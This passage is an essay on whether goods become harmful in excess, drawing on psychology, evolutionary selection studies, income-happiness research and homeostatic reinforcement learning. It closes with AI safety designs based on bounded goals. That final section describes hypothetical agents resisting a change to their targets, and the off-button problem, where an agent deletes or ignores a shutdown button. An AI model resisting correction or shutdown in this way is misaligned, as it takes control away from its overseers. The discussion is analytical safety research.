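In *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021) tested the common belief that intelligence stops helping, or starts to hurt, above an IQ of 100 or 120. They used four long-running studies of 48,558 people in the United States and Britain who took ability tests when young, and compared the scores with later education, work, health and social life.

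Most outcomes either improved steadily with ability or were almost unrelated to it. On average, allowing for a curve explained an extra 0.1% of the variation between people, compared with the 9% that Pierce and Aguinis cite for conscientiousness. The few larger curves generally did not reappear in the other studies or at other ages. The researchers found no point at which more ability stopped being useful or became harmful.

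Creativity may be a partial exception. *Relationship Between Intelligence and Creative Potential* found that creativity scores rose by about 0.10 points per point of intelligence up to an intelligence score of about 102, and by only about 0.03 points above it, so the relationship flattened but did not turn down. Even below the bend, intelligence explained only about 0.3% of the variation in creativity, and a model with a bend fitted only slightly better than a straight line.

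### Too many options

Choice is one of Grant and Schwartz's main examples, although it is not a trait, and perhaps the most famous case of too much of a good thing. In an experiment by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper (2000), shoppers passed a tasting table with either 6 or 24 jams. The larger display attracted more people, but only 3% of those who stopped there bought a jam, compared with 30% of those who stopped at the smaller one.

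Results from later experiments varied widely. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 50 published and unpublished experiments with 5,036 participants and found that larger selections had almost no effect on average, though they discouraged people in some experiments and helped them in others.

Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015), in *Choice overload*, used 99 results from 7,202 participants to look for the conditions that explain this variation. They found that a large selection is more likely to cause trouble when the options are hard to compare, when the decision itself is difficult, when people do not know what they want, and when they want to choose with little effort. Someone who already knows their favourite jam may benefit from a larger selection.

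Neither review establishes an inverted U, because most of these experiments compared one small selection with one large one. An experiment that tries many sizes, like the one with pens, is better suited to finding a peak, but it would need to be much larger and cover more than one kind of product. The conditions identified in 2015 at least let researchers predict when more options will hurt, which makes the claim easier to test.

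### Which curves turn down?

The table groups the findings by the best evidence on their shape.

| Shape | Finding | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Turns down | Competition and patents | 354 observations of industries |
| Turns down | Age and the importance of a partner's wish for children | More than 16,000 women |
| Turns down in some conditions | Number of options and satisfaction or purchases | 7,202 people |
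| Levels off, or no clear downturn | Talent and results in international football | 415 team records |
| Levels off, or no clear downturn | AI use and rated creativity | 188 pairs |
| Keeps rising, but more slowly | Talent and wins in the NBA | 1,417 team-seasons |
| Keeps rising, but more slowly | Intelligence and creativity | – |
| Keeps rising | Intelligence and most life outcomes | 48,558 people |
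| Keeps rising | Conscientiousness and relationships, work and health | – |

None of the curves that turn down involves a good trait. Assertiveness is the best remaining candidate, because people complained directly about leaders who had too much of it, and that evidence does not depend on fitting a quadratic curve. But assertiveness is not good in the way that health is, since it partly means pressing one's own wishes against other people's. Grant and Schwartz may still be right about optimism or volunteering, but testing this would require studies with many people at the high end and a method that can distinguish a plateau from a decline.

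Bateson's rule holds up less well for psychological traits than it did for nutrients. Toxicologists can give an animal ten times its normal intake of selenium, but psychologists can't raise a person's conscientiousness far beyond the human range. Outcomes could therefore worsen at levels no one has reached, just as B12 might become toxic at doses nobody takes. Within the human range, more intelligence or conscientiousness appears to be better for most of the outcomes that researchers have measured.

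## How general is non-monotonic value?

A good has non-monotonic value if more of it helps at first and harms later. In its weak form, the claim that all goods are like this means only that some amount of each would do harm, even if that amount is unrealistically large. This is true of anything physical, because a large enough mass of it would crush a person. Since it is equally true of vitamin B12, selenium and sand, it cannot help anyone decide how much of something to have. It also doesn't obviously apply to goods without mass, such as knowledge.

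The stronger claim is that goods become harmful within the range that people or organisms encounter. This is an empirical claim that could be false. Selenium fits it, because supplements have poisoned people, but B12 taken by mouth doesn't fit, as far as anyone has found. Someone defending Bateson's rule can fall back on the weaker claim whenever a counterexample turns up, so a fair test requires fixing the range before looking at the data.

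The right range of amounts to consider also depends on who is acting. Bateson worried about civilisations that maximise single variables, and a determined maximiser can reach amounts that no animal would encounter. A curve that rises across the amounts found in ordinary life is therefore only weak evidence about what happens far beyond them.

### Why curves turn down

Many optima arise because the benefit of a good levels off while its drawbacks keep growing. Suppose x units of a good bring a benefit of 10·ln(1 + x) and drawbacks of c per unit, in money, side effects or anything else. The net value peaks where the benefit of one more unit equals its drawbacks, at x = 10/c − 1. The table shows the net value for three choices of c.

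| Amount | Cost of 1 per unit | Cost of 0.1 per unit | No cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 14 (peak) | 22 | 23 |
| 50 | −11 | 34 | 39 |
| 99 | −53 | 36 (peak) | 46 |
| 500 | −438 | 12 | 62 |

A tenfold fall in cost moves the peak from 9 units to 99, and the free good has no peak. If nobody ever has more than 50 units, the value of the good that peaks at 99 always rises with quantity in practice.

A shared budget of time or energy can produce an optimum even if the good itself is harmless. Suppose a bird has 16 hours of daylight to divide between finding food and guarding its nest, and the number of chicks it raises is proportional to the product of the hours spent on each. The best split is 8 and 8, which gives a product of 64. Twelve hours of feeding and four of guarding gives only 48, because the bird gets the extra food by leaving its nest unguarded for longer. This kind of optimum disappears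 if the good takes nothing from the budget, or enlarges it. For example, a bird that digests its food more efficiently has more time for both tasks.

Evolved set points are another cause. Human enzymes, membranes and nerves evolved to work together at about 37°C, so a large departure in either direction disrupts them. The harm comes from a mismatch with the rest of the body, so this kind of set point can exist only where other parts have adapted to a particular value.

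These causes suggest when to expect a monotone relationship. If an organism can discard, store or ignore a surplus without effort or harm, too much is never worse than enough, so the curve cannot turn down. Excess vitamin B12 comes close to this, and so does money in a bank account.

### A test on wild animals and plants

Evolutionary biologists have a lot of data on how often a trait's optimum lies within its ordinary range. They measure a trait, such as body length, in many members of a wild population and record how long each survives or how many offspring it has. Directional selection favours individuals at one end of the trait's range, stabilising selection favours those in the middle, and disruptive selection favours those at both ends. If most traits had an optimum near their present average, stabilising selection should be much more common than disruptive selection.

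The usual method, which Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold published in 1983, fits a quadratic curve:

w = α + βz + ½γz²

Here w is an individual's fitness relative to the population's average and z is its trait value, in standard deviations from the mean. β measures the slope and γ the curvature. If γ is negative, the curve has a peak at z = −β/γ.

Kingsolver, Hoekstra and colleagues (2001), in *The strength of phenotypic selection in natural populations*, collected more than 2,500 estimates of selection from 63 studies of 62 species. The estimates of γ were spread fairly evenly around zero, and most were not statistically significant. Kingsolver and Diamond (2011), in *Phenotypic Selection in Natural Populations*, added newer studies, for a total of 143 studies and 4,651 estimates, and again found little sign that stabilising selection was more common than disruptive selection for most traits.

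| Type of trait | Median slope β (estimates) | Median curvature γ (estimates) |
|---|---|---|
| Body size | 0.09 (363) | −0.04 (186) |
| Other body measurements | 0.03 (1,395) | Under 0.01 (520) |
| Timing, such as flowering date | −0.08 (633) | Under 0.01 (330) |
| Other life-history traits | 0.03 (370) | −0.02 (68) |

Body size was the exception, with 66% of its curvature estimates below zero. But 70% of its slope estimates were above zero, so larger individuals usually did better. With the two medians, the formula gives a peak 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, a size that only about 1% of individuals would exceed if size followed a bell curve. This is only a rough illustration, because the two medians come from different sets of studies. Bateson's giant horse may well have collapsed, but its size was far outside the range in which wild animals vary.

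Many of the published curvatures were too small because of an arithmetic mistake. Standard software fits a term qz², whereas the Lande-Arnold equation has ½γz², so biologists must double q to get γ. In *Estimating Nonlinear Selection Gradients Using Quadratic Regression Coefficients*, Stinchcombe, Agrawal and colleagues (2008) found 33 papers in the journal *Evolution* that reported γ and asked their authors whether they had doubled q. Of the 32 papers with a clear answer, 25 (78%) reported γ without doubling q.

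The mistake made typical curvature look 25 to 40% weaker than it was, and in an affected study it puts the apparent peak twice as far from the mean as it should be. But doubling an estimate to correct it doesn't change its sign or statistical significance. With or without the correction, 51.6% of the 673 estimates in those papers are negative, which is about what chance would give. Kingsolver and Diamond also got the same overall results with doubled values.

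Even a negative γ does not prove that fitness declines past a peak. *Estimating the relationship between fitness and metabolic rate* uses "stabilising" only for negative curvature without directional selection, and "concave" for negative curvature with it. A concave curve may just be levelling off, and a quadratic fit cannot distinguish this from a decline, as with the logarithm in the previous section.

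Kingsolver and Diamond also looked for trade-offs that a shared budget would cause. In 304 comparisons, researchers had measured selection on the same trait through two parts of fitness, such as survival and number of offspring. Selection through both parts favoured the same direction in 57% of cases and cancelled out almost exactly in only 2%. But differences in living conditions could hide some trade-offs. An animal in a rich territory may both live longer and breed more, just as a richer household may have both a larger house and a more expensive car, even though its money is limited.

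Total selection on body size was only about 30% as strong as direct selection, which suggests that selection against other traits that go with being large offset much of the advantage of size. Long development time is one plausible example, but too few studies had measured both development time and body size to check.

### Could these studies miss the peaks?

In the fossil record, many species barely change over millions of years, although biologists have watched living populations evolve quickly. The most popular explanation for this "paradox of stasis" is that stabilising selection keeps species near an optimum, but that doesn't explain why field studies so rarely detect such selection.

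Haller and Hendry (2014), in *Solving the Paradox of Stasis*, simulated populations that were always under stabilising selection, then surveyed them as a field biologist would. Haller (2013) explains in a blog post with the same title that they ran about 2.8 billion regressions and detected curvature fairly infrequently, even though an optimum was always there.

One reason is that a well-adapted population contains few extreme individuals. Suppose an animal of average size has a 50% chance of surviving the winter, and the chance falls to 40% at two standard deviations from the mean and 27.5% at three. Only about five in a sample of 100 animals would be more than two standard deviations from the mean, and their extreme size would cause less than one extra death among them. Other traits and luck also affect survival, and could easily hide such a small difference.

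A population's average trait value can also move back and forth around the optimum. If average body size is slightly below the optimum during a two-year study, larger individuals do better and the biologist reports directional selection. A few years later the average may be above the optimum, and smaller individuals do better. Averaging short studies could therefore hide an optimum that each population keeps crossing. Kingsolver and Diamond found that selection changed direction between consecutive measurements about 25% of the time. But these reversals mostly happened when selection was weak, and they cut the cumulative effect by more than half in only 21% of cases.

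Competition can even make selection around an optimum look disruptive. Haller gives the example of birds whose beaks suit medium-sized seeds. If most birds in the population have such beaks, they compete for the same food, and birds with unusual beaks may temporarily do better. When the model included competition, the curvature Haller and Hendry detected was usually disruptive. A mixture of populations with and without strong competition would produce the even spread around zero that Kingsolver and colleagues found.

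The model shows that the field data are compatible with widespread optima, but not that the optima exist. It also doesn't explain selection on body size. *Persistent directional selection* (2015), a later post on the same blog, objects that this selection is strong and typically favors larger individuals, which would be unexpected if studies were simply failing to detect a peak.

A much larger experiment has since found the missing curvature in one trait. In *Apparent stabilizing selection explains micro- and macroevolution of Drosophila wings*, Brändén and De Lisle (2026) put each fruit fly in a vial with a mate and a rival of its own sex. The mate and the rival both carried a gene for brown eyes, so eye colour showed which offspring belonged to the fly being tested. Complete records for 1,806 flies showed stabilising selection on nearly every aspect of wing shape, mostly because males with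 unusual wings had fewer offspring. The effect was about half as strong as the average reported in wild populations, so a small study could easily have missed it.

Yet the wings themselves probably didn't affect the flies' fitness. The flies lived in vials where they had little need to fly well, and 29 flies that lacked entire cross-veins in their wings reproduced as successfully as the rest. Brändén and De Lisle think that genes that alter wing shape also affect other traits, and that those other effects lower fitness. If so, flies with average wings tend to be fitter, but giving an unusual fly average wings would not help it. An inverted U can therefore appear in observational data even if neither too much nor too little of the measured trait is harmful.

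Many biologists nevertheless assume that complex traits usually have an intermediate optimum. *The divergence of mean phenotypes under persistent Gaussian selection* describes this belief as common but still debated, and adds that theorists often use a bell-shaped fitness curve partly because it simplifies the mathematics. The field data neither confirm nor refute the belief, but they count against optima so close and so sharp that ordinary variation reveals them.

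### Does more money stop helping?

Money was Bateson's one exception, though he suspected that it too might become toxic to its owners. Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton seemed to find a limit in 2010, when they reported from more than 450,000 responses to a US survey that day-to-day happiness rose with household income up to about $75,000 a year and then levelled off. *Happiness, income satiation and turning points around the world* (Jebb, Tay and colleagues, 2018) found a similar limit for emotional well-being, at $60,000 to $75,000, in a worldwide survey of over 1.7 million people. The limit for people's overall judgement of their lives was higher, at $95,000.

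Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, found no such plateau. He used a smartphone app to collect about 1.7 million answers from 33,391 employed American adults about how they felt at that moment. Average happiness rose linearly with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income went with about the same gain.

Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed the smartphone data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) compared people from different income groups who had the same happiness rank within their own group. Someone at the 15th percentile, for example, is happier than 15% of people with a similar income. The table shows how steeply happiness rose with the logarithm of income at several ranks.

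| Percentile of happiness | Slope up to $100,000 | Slope above $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5th | 2.34 | 0.25 |
| 15th | 1.90 | 0.34 |
| 20th | 1.84 | 0.62 |
| 25th | 1.52 | 1.12 |
| 35th | 1.26 | 1.21 |

Happiness levelled off only among the least happy 15 to 20%. The researchers suggest that money doesn't relieve some of the misery left at high incomes, such as bereavement or depression. In the middle of the distribution, happiness kept rising at about the same rate, and among the happiest 30% the rise appeared to speed up.

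The 2010 study had overstated the plateau because of its questions. Respondents could answer only yes or no to whether they had felt happy, smiled a lot or enjoyed themselves the day before. At high incomes, the average score was already 89% of the maximum. The survey could therefore identify unhappy people but not distinguish contented people from delighted ones, and a ceiling like this can make a benefit appear to stop.

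The effect is small. Median happiness differed by about five points out of 100 between incomes of $15,000 and $250,000, which is roughly four doublings. If the pattern continued, another ten points would require an income of about $69 million. The data also compare different people at one time, so they do not show how a raise would affect any one person.

Bennedsen (2024), in *Income and emotional well-being*, challenged the $100,000 dividing line that the earlier researchers had carried over from the 2010 study. He used the same data but put the break where the two fitted lines matched the data best, which was between $175,000 and $250,000. Above the break, happiness was flat at all five ranks he examined, including the happiest. But only three of the survey's 15 income brackets lie above the break, so the flat line is based on very few distinct incomes. Bennedsen says more research is needed.

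In 2024, Killingsworth looked for a plateau among the very rich. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can money buy happiness for millionaires*, he compared a large US sample with two groups of ultra-wealthy people. BNN Bloomberg's *You can never have too much money, happiness researcher finds* (2024) reports that the wealthy groups rated their lives at 5.5 to 6 out of 7, compared with about 4.6 for people earning around $100,000. They were also significantly happier than people earning more than $500,000. These results make a general plateau at $200,000 less likely, but they do not directly contradict Bennedsen's, because a person's rating of their life differs from their mood at a given moment.

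Some surveys find no relationship between income and daily happiness. *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness, but Are Richer People Less Happy* cites research that found this in the American Time Use Survey, and a similar result from Germany.

Even a plateau would not be the toxicity that Bateson suspected, because that would require richer people to be worse off. The best evidence of this concerns stress. Akkiraju and Rao (2025), in *Higher income is associated with greater life satisfaction, and more stress*, analysed surveys of 2.05 million US adults. The share who had felt stressed for much of the previous day fell as household income rose to about $63,000, then increased at higher incomes. The exact turning point is uncertain because the data had only eight income brackets, and the top one combined everyone above $120,000.

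Stressed people were less satisfied with their lives at every level of income, but satisfaction still rose with income overall, so the growing harm from stress did not outweigh the benefit of earning more. Akkiraju and Rao mention one study in which life satisfaction fell above a personal income of $105,000, but most research has found that it keeps rising well beyond $200,000.

The evidence therefore supports Bateson's exception for money more than his suspicion about it. Within the range studied, people with more money have equal or greater well-being, on average. These surveys do not measure how the pursuit of money affects other people or the natural world, which was a large part of his complaint.

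### Which cases researchers study

Nobody has taken a random sample of goods and measured how many turn harmful at high levels. The known cases are the ones researchers chose to study, and a downturn is more surprising than a steady rise. Boersma and Elser went looking for declines, and the claim about too much talent in sport drew attention because it was surprising. A literature built this way will make inverted Us look more common than they are.

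Other choices can make optima seem rarer than they are. Kingsolver and Diamond point out that biologists may pick traits because they expect directional selection, and that the Kingsolver and Diamond dataset covers only natural variation. Experiments that alter the trait or the environment might reveal more optima. People and animals also avoid excess when they can. Someone who feels ill after three drinks rarely takes a fourth, so a survey of how much people choose to drink includes few amounts large enough to show the harm.

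Experimenters can get past this problem by giving large doses, but only of some things. That is one reason the evidence of harm from excess is strongest for nutrients.

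## Does an optimum in a means show that the final goal is bounded?

An inverted U between X and Y shows how much X produces the most Y, but not how much Y to want. People want a means for what it brings about and a final goal for itself, so a means can have an optimum whether or not the final goal has a limit.

Suppose a plot treated with x kilograms of fertiliser yields 10√x − x sacks of grain. The first term is the extra growth, and the second is the damage from too much fertiliser. The slope is 5/√x − 1, which is zero at x = 25.

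| Fertiliser on the plot (kg) | Yield (sacks) |
|---|---|
| 4 | 16 |
| 16 | 24 |
| 25 | 25 |
| 36 | 24 |
| 64 | 16 |
| 100 | 0 |

A grower who wants as much grain as possible will never put more than 25 kilograms of fertiliser on a plot, because more would shrink the harvest. But the grower still wants every plot there is, since each one can yield 25 sacks. A hundred kilograms of fertiliser produces nothing on one plot but 100 sacks when spread evenly over four. The optimum limits how much fertiliser the grower puts on each plot without limiting how much land the grower wants.

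A neighbour who needs only 25 sacks would fertilise a single plot in the same way. If a person's satisfaction rises with the harvest, it is highest at the amount of fertiliser that gives the largest harvest, whether satisfaction follows a straight line, a logarithm or a curve with a ceiling. An observer therefore cannot infer the shape of the final goal from the position of the peak. To tell the two growers apart, the observer would have to offer each a second plot.

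### What evolution favours and what animals want

Hunger and body temperature have set points that evolved through reproductive success. Animals that kept their temperature near the right level left more descendants, and there is no number of descendants beyond which natural selection stops favoring more. A variant that leaves three surviving offspring spreads at the expense of one that leaves two, and a variant that leaves four spreads faster still.

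Evolution does not want anything, however, and most animals do not pursue descendants as such. In mammals, reproduction is not a primary reinforcer (something an animal finds rewarding without having to learn its value), according to *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), a reply to researchers who had argued that maximising a single reward could produce intelligence. Reproduction results from the animal satisfying many separate wants, such as food, water, social bonds and sexual contact.

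Selection by a criterion with no upper limit has thus produced animals with limited drives. We therefore cannot infer from an animal's set point that whatever it serves is limited, or from an unlimited criterion behind the drives that the animal itself is insatiable.

### Reward as the relief of a drive

In homeostatic reinforcement learning, an animal's reward is the fall in a drive such as thirst. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) proves that an animal that maximises this reward also keeps its body as close to the set point as it can, provided that it gives less weight to later rewards.

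The first section showed that, without discounting, the total reward equals the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, whatever path the animal takes. The hypothetical example below compares three ways of quenching a thirst of 10 in two steps. The discount factor γ is 0.9, so a reward one step later counts for 90% as much.

| Thirst over time | Rewards | Total, no discounting | Total, discounted | Discounted sum of later thirst |
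|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 0, 0 | 10, then 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 10, 10, 0 | 0, then 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 10, 20, 0 | −10, then 20 | 10 | 8 | 20 |

An animal that did not discount would be indifferent between drinking at once and first becoming dangerously thirsty. With discounting, the total reward for any path that ends at the set point is:

discounted reward = starting drive − (1 − γ) × discounted sum of later drives

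The starting drive is fixed and 1 − γ is positive, so the path with the most reward is always the path with the least deviation.

This proof shows that two descriptions of behaviour are equivalent, but it assumes the set point, so it is not evidence that all of an animal's goals have set points. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that stability and survival may be means to reproduction, and that a parent may sacrifice both for its young. Their theory covers only rewards that have a corresponding regulatory system, and they leave social rewards and the appeal of novelty for later work.

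*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) reviews attempts to extend the idea of homeostasis. One proposal is that people's financial goals work as set points for money. Recent experiments also suggest that brain circuits signal a lack of company much as they signal hunger.

### Biological needs as constraints

A more radical argument is that animals do not maximise anything, even closeness to a set point. In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2026) argue that a biological drive works as a minimum requirement to satisfy, because temperature, acidity and similar variables have lethal limits. They add that there may be no single reward that can represent such a goal. Their example is an animal that gathers food while keeping its risk of death within a fixed limit.

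Suppose a bird can feed in the open or under cover, and will accept at most a 2% risk of death over a season (an invented figure).

| Time spent in the open | Food per day | Risk of death | Within budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0% | Yes |
| Half | 6 | 2% | Yes |
| All | 10 | 4% | No |

The bird's best choice is to spend half its time in the open. But if the bird maximises its average reward, this mixture's score is the average of the two pure strategies' scores, so it can never be higher than both. For example, if the reward is food minus 2 units for each percentage point of risk, all three rows score 2, so the half-and-half strategy only ties with the other two.

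The bird also violates independence, one of the conditions that preferences must meet for a single reward to represent them. Independence requires that someone who prefers A to B still prefers A after mixing each with the same option in the same proportion. The bird prefers staying under cover to staying in the open, because staying in the open exceeds its risk budget. Mixing each strategy half-and-half with staying under cover reverses this preference, because the first still brings 2 units of food while the second now brings 6 at an acceptable risk.

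The argument depends on the budget being rigid. A bird that would accept a 2.1% risk for a large enough meal is trading food against risk, and a reward function can describe that trade. Hamidi and Deacon concede that having several needs does not rule out a single reward, because a fixed drive function combines them into one number. Keramati and Gutkin's function does this, and also reproduces the way hunger suppresses interest in other things, such as sex. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* treats homeostatic regulation as ordinary maximisation of expected utility, where utility falls with distance from the set point.

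Even a rigid constraint does not make the final goal bounded. The bird accepts only a fixed amount of risk, but within that limit it takes as much food as it can, and it would gather more if a safer feeding ground appeared.

Hamidi and Deacon also treat the organism's final goal, to persist long enough to replicate, as a pass-or-fail requirement. They argue that evolution produces organisms that nobody can rank on one scale, such as grass and grasshoppers. But selection can still favour one grasshopper over another in the same field. And although each organism can meet the requirement in full, a lineage must meet it again in every generation, so it never finishes doing so.

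An optimum in a means therefore does not prove that the final goal is bounded. It could still be evidence of what humans want, an example of a design that works in living agents, or a reason to be careful about pushing a measured benefit too far.

### As evidence of what humans want

If human motives grew out of drives like hunger and thirst, many of them may also have a point at which a person has had enough. Pihlakas takes a similar view. *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential* states that excess harms the objective that someone maximises, "not just as a side effect on other objectives". According to an addendum, however, some instrumental goals, such as accumulating money or building protection against future risks, could be unbounded. One reason for the difference is that people can save money for later but can't drink next year's water in advance.

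On this view, the ends have a limit but the means does not, which is the reverse of the grower's situation. Both combinations are possible, which is another reason not to infer the shape of one from the shape of the other.

The claim that excess harms the objective itself is true of a variable with a target, such as the amount of water in the body. It is less clear for health. Drinking so much water that it dilutes the blood makes a person less healthy, so this example doesn't show whether a person can be too healthy.

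A more direct approach is to ask people how much they want. Hornsey, Bain and colleagues, in *How much is enough in a perfect world* (2018), surveyed 2,392 people in nine countries and regions, then 5,650 people in 27. Participants chose the levels of happiness, pleasure, freedom, health and self-esteem they would ideally have if there were no practical limits. Average ideals mostly fell between 70 and 80 on scales from 0 to 100. In the first survey, fewer than one person in ten chose the maximum for happiness, but more than a third did for health.

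Two questions set no upper limit on answers. The average ideal IQ in the first survey was about 123. The median ideal lifespan was 90 years, or 120 if a pill could keep people young. But 29.3% of participants said they would like to live forever if they had the pill.

These answers are good evidence against the idea that everyone wants as much as possible of every good thing, but weaker evidence of fixed limits. A score of 100 for happiness meant "only happiness, no sadness ever", so a person who chose 80 may have wanted some sadness, perhaps because they thought it would make them wiser or kinder. In that case they were treating happiness partly as a means. The question about IQ came with a diagram whose highest label was 160, which may have discouraged higher answers.

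The ideals also varied with culture. In countries shaped by traditions such as Buddhism and Confucianism, the median ideal lifespan with eternal youth was 100 years, compared with 150 elsewhere. This difference is hard to explain by evolved set points.

Money is a useful test of Pihlakas's division because it is the standard example of an unbounded means. Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people how much money they would want in their absolutely ideal life. The options ran from $10,000 to $100 billion, according to *Is modern economics built on a lie*, an article from CUSP, a research centre on sustainable prosperity. In 86% of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less. Between 8% and 39% of people in each country wanted as much as they could get.

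Economists replied that new wants replace the ones people satisfy, and cited a 16-year US survey. Bain and Bongiorno (2024), in *Are people’s economic wants insatiable*, reanalysed the full data from 11,865 people and found that about a third reported no unfulfilled economic wants. People with higher incomes had fewer unfulfilled wants on average.

Many people's desire for money, then, is satiable, although money is usually seen as a means that people want without limit. The amount people say would be enough may still differ from the amount that would benefit them. *Experienced well-being rises with income* found no income at which happiness stopped rising, and Knowledge at Wharton quotes Killingsworth's suggestion that this continuing rise counts against the worry "that we’re not chasing what really makes us happy".

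Some human ends are also hard to classify as bounded under Pihlakas's division. The people who wanted to live forever did not name a length of life that would be enough. Curiosity is another example, since a scientist who answers one question often finds more. Concern for others is a third. A doctor who has cured a thousand patients has no less reason to cure the next one, because that patient's life is worth as much as the first's.

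Someone who wants everyone to have enough water wants more of it for a larger population, just as a farm needs more than a single plot. Each person may need only about two litres a day, but a hundred people need 200. The total also grows over time. One person drinking two litres a day drinks 73,000 litres in a century, and no finite amount would last someone who lived forever. Even if every need of every person has an optimum at each moment, the total value of meeting those needs can keep growing with the number of people and the length of their lives.

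An optimum in a means is therefore some evidence that a person's wants are bounded when those wants concern their own consumption over a short period. An AI system that treats a user's wish for food, company or entertainment as unlimited will usually be wrong. The evidence is much weaker for health, long life, knowledge and the good of other people, where it would matter most whether human values are bounded.

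### As a design that works in living agents

The case for copying biology does not require human values to be bounded. Animals have regulated themselves around set points for hundreds of millions of years while balancing many needs in changing environments. In one of Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, an agent began 30 units from its set point and did not know which actions were good. Over a million trials, it never moved more than 40 units from the set point. The simulated agents also preferred a steady supply of food to a risky one with the same average, because they were penalized more for rare large deviations than for frequent small ones. Yoshida and colleagues report that researchers have since used the same framework to control real robots.

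Those simulations used a very simple world, where each action moved the agent one unit up or down. Real animals with set points do make mistakes, and overeating is the clearest case. Keramati and Gutkin model it by adding a fixed bonus T to the reward for very tasty food, however hungry the animal is. If drive is the squared distance from the set point and each portion adds K units of energy, the bonus has the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2K). With portions of 1 unit and a bonus of 6, the agent eats 3 units too much.

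The set point still limits how much this agent eats, which supports the design to some extent. But the agent regulates to the wrong level, because its sense of reward suits foods that were common in the past. Animals also seek saccharin, which tastes sweet but provides no energy. *Satisfied, Not Solving* describes an artificial counterpart, in which an agent relieves a drive without doing what the drive was for.

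Set points can also move. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that a set point that adapts to experience could help explain drug tolerance, addiction and obesity. A moving target can be bounded at every moment and still have no overall limit. Someone who wants $1 million and raises the target by 10% each time they reach it will want more than $10 million after 25 increases.

It is also unclear whether limited drives are what keep animals from extremes. A lion stops hunting once it has eaten, but it also has no way to freeze meat or fence in a herd of antelope. Humans have much the same physical needs as other mammals, and they have used storage, trade and organisation to transform most of the planet to meet those needs. Biology therefore shows that agents with set points can survive and learn, but it provides much weaker evidence about how such agents would behave with far greater abilities, because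 almost all the examples come from agents with little ability to go to extremes.

### As caution about extrapolation

The inference is strongest as a warning that a benefit measured over a small range may reverse beyond it. For example, some earlier models made the reward from food proportional to portion size multiplied by the animal's hunger. This is a good approximation for small portions, but Keramati and Gutkin's model predicts an inverted U, with reward rising and then falling as portions grow. The table applies both models to an animal 10 units short of its set point, with drive again equal to the squared distance from that point.

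| Portion k | Straight-line model, 20k | Relief of drive, 20k − k² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 19 |
| 2 | 40 | 36 |
| 5 | 100 | 75 |
| 10 | 200 | 100 |
| 20 | 400 | 0 |
| 25 | 500 | −125 |

An experimenter who had tried only portions of 1 and 2 might see little difference between the models. A system that learned the straight-line rule from those data and then chose the largest portion available would predict a reward of 500 but do harm. A more powerful system can move further beyond the data.

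Selenium, phosphorus and fertiliser are all reasons to take this possibility seriously. The warning holds even if only some goods have an optimum, as long as nobody can always tell in advance which ones do. It applies equally to money, intelligence and anything else whose benefits researchers have measured only within the human range.

Some curves keep rising past the tested range, so an agent that never went beyond it would miss any benefits there. It is usually sensible to try a promising but untested dose on a small scale and watch for harm, rather than forbid it or apply it everywhere.

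That response does not depend on a bounded final goal. The grower who wants unlimited grain also has good reason to try a new dose of fertiliser on one plot before using it on the whole farm. If the trial succeeds, this grower will treat every plot and look for more land.

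## Would a bounded goal keep an AI system from extreme behaviour?

The best-known hypothetical failure in AI safety is the paperclip maximiser, an AI system told to make as many paperclips as possible that turns all available matter, including people, into paperclips. An instruction to make exactly 100 seems to avoid this, because the agent can finish. Several research groups have proposed designs based on that idea, two of which draw on biology. Critics reply that an agent with a limited goal can still find unlimited uses for resources, such as making sure it has met the goal.

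### Several goals with targets

In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, Pihlakas proposes giving an agent several goals at once and scoring it with the homeostatic formula from the first section, which subtracts the weighted squared distance from each target. Squaring makes the agent prioritise the goal furthest from its target. Suppose food and water have equal weight, and the agent is 8 units short of water and 2 short of food. One more unit of water cuts its loss from 64 to 49, a gain of 15 points. One more unit of food cuts its loss from 4 to 1, a gain of 3. An agent that added up its supplies would value the two units equally, and might collect huge amounts of food while it had nothing to drink.

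Pihlakas expects an agent with bounded goals to become idle once they are all met. An agent with a target of 100 paperclips would make about that many and then rest, as long as its other goals were met. He also expects balance, because an extreme effort on one goal usually pushes others off target. He would limit even safety goals, because an agent with an unlimited goal of confirming that it had done no harm could spend all its resources on checking.

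Pihlakas also expects an agent with bounded goals to be easier to interrupt. A paperclip maximiser always loses by being shut down, since it could have made more paperclips, but an agent that has met its targets loses little. He would design the agent to assume that its targets may change, which makes long-term planning less useful to it, and would include goals such as being agreeable and not harming its operators.

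These additions are necessary because the formula alone does not make an agent accept new targets. Suppose an agent has 100 paperclips and its operators want to lower the target to 50. Its present formula deducts 2,500 points for ending up with 50, so an agent that judges the future by its present targets has a reason to resist the change.

It is hard to remove an agent's reason to tamper with its off button without creating another problem. *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, the transcript of a 2017 talk by Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes one attempt. Researchers can adjust the agent's scores so that it expects to do equally well whether or not someone presses the button. The agent then has no reason to tamper with the button, but it plans as if nobody will ever press it. It would accept a software update that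 deleted the button, or build other agents that ignored it.

Pihlakas lists further problems with his design. An agent that balanced its needs at every moment would run back and forth between food and water and collect little of either. If a target is impossible to reach, that goal remains the furthest from satisfied and the agent spends all its effort on it, so the agent must be able to give up on it. He has used similar formulas for about 15 years in software that plans staff schedules. This shows the formulas can balance competing goals, but scheduling software has few opportunities to do anything extreme.

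### Limits on repetition

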